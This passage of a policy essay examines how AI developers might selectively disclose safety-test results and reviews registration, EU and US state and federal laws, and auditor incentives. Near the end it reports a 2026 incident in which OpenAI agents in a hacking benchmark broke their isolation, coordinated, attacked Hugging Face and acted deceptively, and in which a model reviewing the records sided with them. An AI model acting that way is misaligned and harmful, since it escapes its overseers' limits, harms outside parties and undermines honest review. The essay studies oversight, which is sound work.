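Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested whether people make such corrections. They recruited 414 students at Columbia University and New York University and assigned each the role of sender or receiver for 30 rounds. Each round used an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. Both urns held balls marked A, B, C or D, but A balls made up 45% of the red urn and only 10% of the yellow one. The sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of those balls to the receiver, who then estimated the probability that the urn was red. The receiver earned more when the estimate was accurate, while the sender earned more when it was high, whatever the urn's colour.

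The experiment had six versions. In three of them, the sender drew one, ten or fifty balls and could show at most one, and in the other three, the sender drew three, ten or fifty and could show at most three. Receivers knew how many balls the sender drew and the most it could show.

The yellow urn works like the unsafe model at the start of this section. Ten draws from it include at least one A 65% of the time. If all senders show an A whenever they have one, a receiver who sees an A should estimate 82% when the sender drew one ball, 60% when it drew ten and 50% when it drew fifty. The receivers' average estimate was 82% for one draw but 64% for fifty, which was too high. Some senders were more candid than the theory assumes, but this justified only a little of the receivers' optimism.

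Farina and colleagues compared receivers' estimates with the best estimates possible given how senders actually behaved. For messages of similar quality, receivers lowered their estimates when the sender had more balls to choose from, but by only 64% to 80% of the right amount. Their estimates after selected evidence were about 10 to 12 percentage points too high in three of the four versions that allowed selection, and about 5 points too high in the other. The researchers can explain this pattern by assuming that some receivers allow fully for selection while others take the evidence at face value, but the averages alone do not show how many receivers are in each group.

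Most senders were selective, but a minority avoided misleading the receiver. When senders could show three balls out of fifty, 17% of them typically held back their best balls if the urn was yellow. These senders earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best. A company whose release depends on the result would be more tempted than these students to show only its best results.

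The experiment also casts doubt on the value of forcing senders to show as many balls as they are allowed to. Senders who had drawn ten or fifty balls nearly always did so anyway, so such a rule would have changed almost nothing. Letting senders show three balls instead of one helped a great deal when they had drawn ten, raising the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate from 0.26 to 0.62, but there was no significant gain when they had drawn fifty. Similarly, a regulator that requires three test results gains little if the developer can pick them from fifty.

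A regulator's staff would have more expertise and time than these students. But the students knew how many balls the sender had drawn, and a regulator usually doesn't know how many tests a developer has run.

### Registering tests in advance

Registration is meant to supply that figure. Before running a test, the developer would file a description of it with an outside body, including the model version, the prompts or the method for choosing them, the scoring rule and the pass mark. The developer would later have to report the result, and the regulator could treat a missing result as a failure. Registered tests would then be observed in the sense used here, but the developer could still run others unobserved.

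Registering a test before running it protects well against lucky passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a test, and its developer runs ten tests in secret, gets one pass and then registers a repeat of that test with new prompts. The chance of passing again is still only 10%, so the secret tests gained the developer nothing. An auditor that repeats the test with new prompts provides the same protection, but one that reuses the original prompts may reproduce the lucky pass.

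Registration is less effective against a developer that uses secret tests to find out which exercises its model can reliably pass. If the model does badly on long cyber-range exercises but well on short ones, the developer can register only the short ones. To prevent this, someone other than the developer has to choose the tests or at least set a minimum list. Farina and colleagues note that narrowing the sender's choice in this way can also reduce what the receiver learns, since a sender with more evidence to choose from may have something more informative to show.

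Medicine has long experience with registering trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. By then, researchers were registering their trials and declaring the main outcome in advance.

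The comparison can't show how much of this large fall registration caused. Registration became normal at about the same time for all such trials, so there is no group of unregistered trials from the later period. Standard treatment for heart disease had also improved, which would make it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. The proportion of trials that compared the treatment with a placebo had not changed, and industry sponsorship made no difference to the results.

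If registration was the main cause, it probably worked by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. The institute had paid for all of these trials, so researchers could hardly have hidden a whole one. An AI developer could report only the most flattering of several scores from one exercise, or conceal the exercise altogether.

A registry might also discourage testing, as Herresthal's analysis predicts for developers that stop early when observed. The heart trials show no sign of this, since roughly one of the institute's large trials appeared each year in the three decades before 2000 and two a year afterwards. But a public funder has its own reasons for deciding how many trials to run, so its behaviour is little guide to what a company would do. Counting registry entries would not show whether a registry had reduced testing either, because there is no equally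 complete count of earlier trials.

Secret testing is also easier in AI than in medicine. A large drug trial takes years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and thousands of patients, any of whom could reveal that it took place. A developer can run a safety test in an afternoon on its own computers. A registry for AI tests would therefore need some way to detect unregistered runs, such as giving auditors access to the developer's computing logs. The reporting format proposed by Reuel and colleagues does not address this problem, because it records what developers have published about a test and relies on separate registration systems for commitments made beforehand.

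## Laws that require testing, reporting or audits

Whitmeyer and Zhang's case against observed testing assumes that a developer is free to learn nothing. A law can remove that freedom by requiring the developer to run a test. It can also leave testing optional but require the developer to report any results or hire an auditor. But a developer that only has to report its cyber-range scores can comply by never running the exercise, and an audit may show only that a company followed its own rules.

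### A duty to report can discourage testing

Matthews and Postlewaite, in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), studied a seller who can test a product before selling it, when buyers cannot tell whether the seller has tested it. They found that a seller who would test and disclose the results voluntarily may not test if a law requires disclosure.

Suppose that safety levels are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. An exact test costs the developer 0.01, showing the result is free, and the developer cannot prove that it did not test. With no law, if the regulator rated silent developers at 0.5, a developer could test in secret, show any result above 0.5 and hide the rest. This would raise its average rating to 0.625, a gain larger than the cost of the test, so every developer tests. The regulator then knows that a silent developer is hiding a result and lowers its rating of silent developers.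 This leads more developers to show their results, until all results are public. The regulator learns every developer's safety level, and developers end up with an average of 0.49 after paying for the test.

Now suppose a law requires developers to report any result they have, and they obey it. If a developer reports nothing, the regulator knows that no test took place and keeps its estimate at 0.5. A developer that tested would have to report its result, good or bad, and would earn 0.5 on average, minus the 0.01. It does better by not testing, so the regulator learns nothing. The duty to report helps the developer in the same way as observation does in Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, by making it believable that the developer has no bad result to hide.

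The two models differ when there is no law and certificates are free. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, the developer avoids testing by having an auditor certify its ignorance. The example above has no such certificate, so the developer has to test to escape suspicion.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, weigh this loss of testing against what consumers gain when firms must reveal the risks they already know about. Firms look for more information when they can withhold bad news, so voluntary disclosure can be the better rule overall.

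Either effect can be larger. Suppose half of all developers test for their own reasons, such as fixing the product, and the other half would test only to influence the regulator. The table shows the regulator's expected squared error under the same assumptions as before.

| Cost of testing for the second half | No duty to report | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.01) | 0 | 0.042 |
| Too high for any of them to test | 0.057 | 0.042 |

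If testing is cheap, a duty to report results stops half of the developers from testing, and the regulator never sees the results they would have shared. If testing is very expensive, those developers would not have tested anyway, and the duty makes the other half disclose bad results they would have hidden. The case for a reporting law is therefore strongest for tests that developers run regardless of what the regulator does, which probably include many of the large developers' capability tests.

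Polinsky and Shavell find the same trade-off when firms pay for harm only if they were negligent. When firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, regardless of fault, they gain nothing by hiding a risk, and the two disclosure rules work equally well. This reasoning is weaker for a disaster too large for the developer to pay for.

Less testing is not always a loss. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell distinguishes information that helps a buyer use a product better from information that only changes its price. Sellers who can hide bad results spend too much on gathering information. If they must disclose, they stop paying for information that only changes the price, but they still look for useful information because buyers will pay more for a product they can use better. This incentive is weaker for AI safety tests. A regulator can use a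 range score to set better release conditions, but most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise suffer an attack, and they do not pay the developer.

### A duty to test removes the option of ignorance

If the law requires a test, the developer can no longer skip testing and be judged at the regulator's average estimate. The regulator can then observe the testing without causing the developer to stop. How much the regulator learns depends on what the law requires. The table uses the earlier worked example of Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, with a testing cost κ of 0.2, a certification fee γ of 0.25 and a regulator that sees which tests the developer runs.

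| What the law requires | What the developer does | Regulator's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Runs no test | 0.083 |
| A test of the developer's choice | Runs a token test | about 0.083 |
| A pass/fail test with a pass mark of 0.5 | Certifies a pass and stays silent after a fail | 0.021 |
| An exact test | Certifies results above 0.5 | 0.010 |
| An exact test and a certificate for every result | Certifies everything | 0 |

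A regulator that orders a developer to run a test without specifying which one achieves almost nothing, because the developer picks the cheapest and least informative test. Ordering a specific pass/fail test gives the regulator as much as it could get from unobserved testing at the best possible fee, and more demanding orders give it more.

A compulsory certificate also removes the argument for a positive fee, because a developer that fails the test can no longer avoid the fee by staying silent. A cheaper audit then saves the developer money without leaving the regulator less informed.

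The difficulty of the test therefore matters more than whether the law requires one, and someone has to set that difficulty. The developer knows its model best but wants an easy test, and an auditor it pays may want one too. A government has no such interest, but its standards may be out of date by the time they take effect, and it may not know which tests are worth running.

### Who decides how hard the test is

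The European Union comes closest to a general duty to test. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, explains how a developer can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

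Under the Code, developers choose their own mix of methods, such as question sets, simulated tasks and attacks by human experts. They must try to draw out the model's abilities as fully as a realistic attacker could. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or they search properly and find no suitable evaluator. Developers report the results to the EU's AI Office around the time of release.

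A developer could hardly meet that standard with a few hours of hacking puzzles if its rivals were running long cyber-range exercises. But developers and their evaluators largely determine the state of the art, so the standard would rise slowly if they all limited their testing.

American states have mostly let developers set their own standards. Three state laws apply their main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and Illinois's SB 315. Each law requires these developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

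| Rule | Duty to test | Duty to report | Duty to undergo an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Code explains it | Yes, by state-of-the-art methods | Results go to the AI Office | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | As the developer's framework provides | Published summaries | None |
| New York RAISE Act | As the developer's framework provides | Published summaries | None |
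| Illinois SB 315 | As the developer's framework provides | Published summaries | Every year from 2028 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) shows how such a duty works. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it defines danger thresholds and assesses whether a model crosses them. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or the length of a range exercise, so a developer can comply by running exercises for a month or an afternoon, depending on what its framework promises.

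A detailed promise therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publishing a plan before the tests has one of the advantages of registration, but only if the plan specifies the exercise and the pass mark.

The definition of catastrophic risk also affects which tests developers must run. The Illinois definition covers foreseeable incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Cyberattacks count when a model carries them out with no meaningful human oversight. Expert-level help for a human attacker counts only if it involves chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer's framework could therefore satisfy the Act by using a cyber range to test what the model can do alone, without testing how much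 it helps a human hacker.

The reporting duty has a similar gap. A developer's published summaries must cover the assessments it conducted under its framework, but not informal exercises that staff ran outside it. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply to a developer that published good scores while hiding worse ones, but someone would first have to discover the hidden scores. Illinois also requires a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models. That requirement alone doesn't oblige a company to test, and a company that makes no assessment has nothing to send. The gap is narrower because the framework must also cover internal use.

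Penalties are small compared with the value of a major release. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, puts the maximum in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If moving the regulator's estimate from 0 to 1 is worth $1 billion, as in the earlier illustration, hiding a result that would lower the estimate by 0.1 would save the developer $100 million. Most of the deterrence would have to come from the risk of lawsuits and damage to the developer's reputation.

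### What Illinois officials see of the audit

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit. Legislators removed an audit clause from an earlier version of the RAISE Act. According to Latham & Watkins, both laws only require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards. A developer could comply by describing a very modest arrangement.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor examines compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, so its main task is to check whether the developer did what it promised in its framework. It also assesses the developer's internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the promised tests were hard enough, so an auditor could accurately certify a developer whose framework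 relied on easy tests.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but cannot make the payment depend on the findings. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for its work, but the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies.

Law firms describe the final step differently. Cooley writes that the developer must publish a redacted version and provide "the audit report" to state officials, which could mean officials receive the whole report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes only a redacted report and finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, also describes a redacted copy.

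The Act requires the developer to send "a copy of the redacted report" to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 30 days of receiving the audit report. If either later asks for access, the Act again provides for the report "with redactions". The developer keeps the full version for as long as it has a frontier model on the market, plus five years.

One clause exempts any unredacted audit report that state officials hold from public-records requests. It protects a report if officials have one, for instance because the developer volunteered it, but doesn't require developers to hand one over. The exemption could still be useful, since a developer with a clean report can show it to officials in full without making it public.

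The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Officials can therefore see that something is missing. They cannot simply assume that it is bad news, as the unravelling argument requires, because a developer with an excellent range score may also redact it to avoid revealing how its defences work. Officials who cannot tell the two cases apart are in much the same position as investors in Dye's model.

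The audit also gives developers a reason to look for problems in private. Levi and colleagues suggest that a developer consider a trial audit before the law requires one, to find and fix problems. The Act does not require the developer to send officials the trial report. Unobserved testing of this kind might make the models safer as well as the official report more favorable. Cooley warns that findings in the compulsory audits could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. A developer that fears this has a reason to keep its framework narrow, so that the auditor has less to examine.

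### California's optional verifiers

Unlike Illinois, California regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the main bill, SB 813, on September 9, 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, confirms the signing and calls the framework voluntary. At least one essay incorrectly says that the bill failed.

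The law creates a type of approved auditor called an independent verification organization. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving these organizations. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The company being assessed may pay reasonable market rates, again provided the payment does not depend on the result. Each approved organization sends the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards, methods and funding, but the law does not require the report to include findings about any particular developer.

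An earlier version of the law would have given the state more control over the test. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a state commission would have written two sets of standards for AI audits, one for compliance with California law and a more advanced one for safety. The final law instead has the agency judge whether an applicant can identify suitable metrics. As in the theory of profit-seeking certifiers, an auditor that wants many clients may propose a test that many of them will pass, unless the agency refuses to approve it.

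SB 813 is the closest of these laws to Whitmeyer and Zhang's model. A developer decides whether to seek an assessment, pays for it and chooses whether to show the result, and the state has no general right to know which assessments took place. The main difference is that no regulator uses the certificate to set conditions of release. The certificate would instead be for customers, insurers and courts.

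The reward for a good certificate may be small. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records an earlier draft of the bill under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless a plaintiff showed otherwise. The enacted version makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, costs matter relative to the reward, so a smaller reward has the same effect as raising both the certification fee and the cost of testing. If the reward is small enough, developers will not test or seek certification.

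A companion law, AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), sets rules for the auditors' conduct. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a state register may audit the controls a company needs to comply with California law. Auditors may not review their own work, and staff who held a relevant job at the audited company must wait 12 months before auditing it. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's existing independence rules instead.

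Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. AB 1405 does not require either of them to send the report to the state, so a company that dislikes the report can keep it private. The agency may, however, obtain information when it investigates a complaint about an auditor. The report must describe the audit's limits, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any gaps in the evidence, so a regulator or customer who receives it can see some of what is missing.

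The independence clauses in Illinois and California do not stop a company from switching auditors the following year, a problem discussed in the next section.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the regulator see much more of the testing. Its July version has two layers of outside review. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year, on terms almost identical to those in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization.

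The licensed organization would judge both whether the developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. The bill defines adequacy as a level of protection at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, a definition that leaves a great deal to judgment. As in California, the organization would propose its own benchmarks and methods, but a federal official would have to find every part of its plan adequate before granting a licence. The official would have to revoke the licence if models the organization had verified proved too dangerous, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

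Its reports, due at least every six months, would go to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. For these assessments, the developer would not have the choice at the centre of Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, which is whether to pass on a bad report after reading it.

The July version is less clear about the annual audits. One clause gives officials access to a redacted audit report on request, as in Illinois. But another requires a developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Because the developer has to publish the audit report, federal officials would apparently get the full version. The bill also covers assistance with cyber weapons, which Illinois omits, so a developer would have more reason to test how much its model helps human hackers.

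Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as the least prescriptive of three serious proposals before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026, is the strictest of these measures on release. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A licensing law like this can give developers a reason to test even if it doesn't explicitly require testing, but they will aim for the least demanding test that wins approval, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's analysis. A regulator under the Act would therefore gain from specifying the tests as well as the required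 result.

Schiff had earlier supported a form of observation, calling independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). If the monitors reported which tests a company ran, the regulator would have observed testing in nearly the full sense. If companies had no duty to test, the monitors might have less testing to observe.

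For now, federal audits depend on the companies' consent. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. A White House task force set the deadline to carry out a voluntary accord the companies signed in September. In a letter to the Senate that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow, and asked for mandatory independent audits and government-written safety standards.

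The order of the deadlines illustrates their concern. The companies must have hired their auditors a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

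## Auditors paid by the developers they certify

Developers hire their own auditors under the White House accord, the Illinois law and California's voluntary scheme. Whitmeyer and Zhang's results depend on auditors being honest, because a certificate in their model always reports the developer's true evidence. But an auditor that wants the developer to hire it again has a reason to make its report more favorable than the evidence.

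Even occasional dishonesty by the auditor makes the regulator's estimates of safety much less accurate. In the earlier worked example, half of all AI models pass, with an average safety of 0.75, and the rest average 0.25. Suppose the auditor also certifies one in five of the failing models. Certified models then average only 0.67, and the regulator's expected squared error doubles from 0.021 to 0.042, even if it knows how often the auditor does this. If the regulator assumes every certificate is honest, the error is 0.046.

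### Shading a finding to keep a client

The agencies that rate bonds and other debt have the same conflict of interest, and Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, built a model of it. A company that wants to sell debt approaches an agency, sees the rating that the agency proposes, and pays only if it wants that rating published. The agency has imperfect information about whether the debt is sound. If it gives a good rating to debt that later defaults, it loses reputation and future business. It therefore inflates the rating when

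fee > chance of exposure × value of the business lost.

Suppose an AI auditor earns $1 million for a certificate and would lose $10 million of later business if a model it had wrongly certified caused a public accident. If the chance of such an accident is 5%, the expected loss is $500,000, so the auditor makes money by certifying a model that should fail. The auditor stays honest only if the chance is above 10%.

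The Illinois and California laws forbid fees that depend on the findings, but they let a developer change auditors the following year. If a strict report would lose the auditor four more years of work at $1 million a year, a lenient one is worth $4 million to the auditor, and the chance of exposure would have to exceed 40% to outweigh that gain. Bolton and colleagues likewise find that credit rating agencies inflate ratings more for issuers that bring them more business. An AI auditor may have only a handful of possible clients, and so depend heavily on each one.

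In the model, inflated ratings are valuable only because some investors take them at face value. Inflation is more likely when there are more such investors and when defaults are rare, as in a boom. A regulator's staff may be more sceptical than these investors, but a law that merely requires a certificate creates demand for lenient auditors even if nobody trusts their certificates.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 supports this account. Bolton and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on bundles of debt that agencies rated between 1997 and 2007. Before settling on a rating, the agencies often adjusted the output of their own risk models, nearly always in the issuer's favour. In the sample, 98.6% of the top-rated portions fell short of the agencies' stated standard for that rating.

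### Shopping among honest auditors

Even if every auditor is honest, a developer can also get a flattering certificate by asking several auditors for an assessment and publishing only the most favorable one. This is selective reporting, like running a test several times and reporting only the best result.

A developer that can choose the best of several audits gains more when the auditors disagree more. Suppose each auditor's score is right on average but typically off by 10 points. The best of three scores is then about 8 points too high on average, and the best of five about 12. If the auditors were typically off by only 2 points, the best of five would be about 2 points too high. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) studied this kind of shopping with truthful rating agencies and found that noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to exploit investors who don't allow for the shopping. AI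 safety tests are noisy because auditors can reasonably choose different prompts, tools and time limits.

More competition among auditors can make matters worse. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, investors could learn more from two agencies than from one, but the second agency also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating. Under a wide range of assumptions, their model market works better with a monopoly. Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal all their information, but his model, unlike theirs, assumes that certifiers commit in advance to what they will disclose.

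The corporate bond market helps to separate shopping by issuers from shading by agencies. The two largest agencies rate almost every corporate bond, so issuers can do little shopping there. Yet Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, which suggests that competition encouraged the agencies to shade their ratings. If issuers shop for ratings, debt with fewer published ratings should perform worse, but Bolton and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed.

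### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on auditors' pay comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they chose and paid. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

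The rules already contained safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

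The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit from a private firm. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, and the other half continued as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
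- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the re-checks found levels above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

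The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of the readings. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities for most readings more than ten times the limit, but for fewer than a tenth of those less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the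 effect is uncertain because a few extremely high readings at plants in the old system account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of each part. They have some weaker evidence on two of the parts.

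| Part | Problem it was meant to solve | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Plants could choose a lenient auditor | None |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Plants could pay for a good report or too little for real work | None |
| Re-checks | Nobody verified the readings | Tentative: auditors under the old system became more accurate after a re-check |
| Pay for accuracy | Honesty earned nothing extra | Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began |

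The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. But every auditor in that system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so another change at the start of the second year could have contributed.

Each part of the reform also depends on the others. An auditor who faced no re-checks could take the higher fee and still invent readings, and if re-checks were the only change, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. The benefit estimate rests mostly on assumptions about the harm from pollution that they call far from definitive. They also warn that the re-checkers might have begun to collude with auditors if the system had lasted longer.

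AI audits have the same conflict of interest, but they would be much harder to re-check. In Gujarat, auditors and re-checkers measured the same substances with the same equipment and compared the results with a legal limit. AI auditing has no such common procedure, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. To repeat a test, a re-checker needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and even then the model may answer differently.

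If auditors earn a bonus for agreeing with the re-check, they could lose it by doing good work. If an auditor gets a model through a cyber-range exercise and the re-checker does not, the auditor has proved that the model has the ability, and the re-checker may have tried less hard. A fair scheme would reward auditors for finding abilities that others missed, but this would not help to judge an auditor that correctly found nothing.

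Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year. But the Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few outside organisations could assess AI rigorously and securely. If only a handful of firms do this work, and an auditor and its re-checker will swap roles next year, each has a reason to go easy on the other.

### Who pays AI evaluators

Donors, governments and the developers themselves fund the testing of frontier AI models. METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, takes no payment from a developer for an independent assessment but accepts free credits to use the developer's models. Donors have helped fill the gap left by such policies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, consider donor funding unpredictable and too small for the number of assessments that governments and the public want.

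Taxpayers fund government institutes such as the UK's AISI, so a developer cannot threaten an institute's income by taking its business elsewhere. The institutes may still need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. In June 2026 the European Union appointed a panel of 60 independent experts, who can trigger the European Commission's powers to investigate by warning it about a dangerous model. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that these arrangements do not settle who pays for the computing that an investigation needs.

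Commercial assessors normally charge the developer. The new state laws are written on the assumption that they will, so this arrangement will probably become more common. Outsiders can rarely see the terms. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts and can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

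Assessors can have financial ties to AI developers beyond the fees they receive. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors often recruit from AI companies, whose former staff may still own shares they cannot yet sell. An assessor's staff may also hope for jobs at the company they are examining.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how a developer can influence an assessor it doesn't pay. In July, while OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, about 1,200 of its AI agents began exchanging messages, although they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation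 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

METR took no fee, but the researchers used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire audit at their lowest level of assurance. The researchers spent the credits on having GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Three people could not have read them all in the six days they spent at OpenAI.

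Other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. It also made plain errors, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of records. The researchers caught these errors but expected they had missed others. They did not notice the model lying but could not rule it out.

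TNW reports that Greenblatt himself called the work a "slop-vestigation", and quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge describing the methods as "unproven and currently flawed tools". Using a rival developer's model would have removed one conflict of interest but sent OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. A model that METR could run on its own computers would have avoided both problems, though it might have been less capable.

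OpenAI probably had more influence through the report's scope, evidence and publication terms than through the credits. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI supplied all the records and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than a hundred direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty.

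The researchers had some protection against these controls. They could describe the terms of the agreement, and they attached a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also checked the records for gaps by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and searching the records for the agents that wrote them. They found the agents for well over 95% of the messages, although OpenAI had supplied the messages too. When the researchers complained that their first set of records was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much larger one.

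METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Removing the fee would not solve this problem, because a developer that controls access can withhold it from a strict assessor, just as a client can withhold next year's contract.

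According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, the three researchers could not run the main model behind the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to it and said its own researchers could not use it either.

### The case for developer payment

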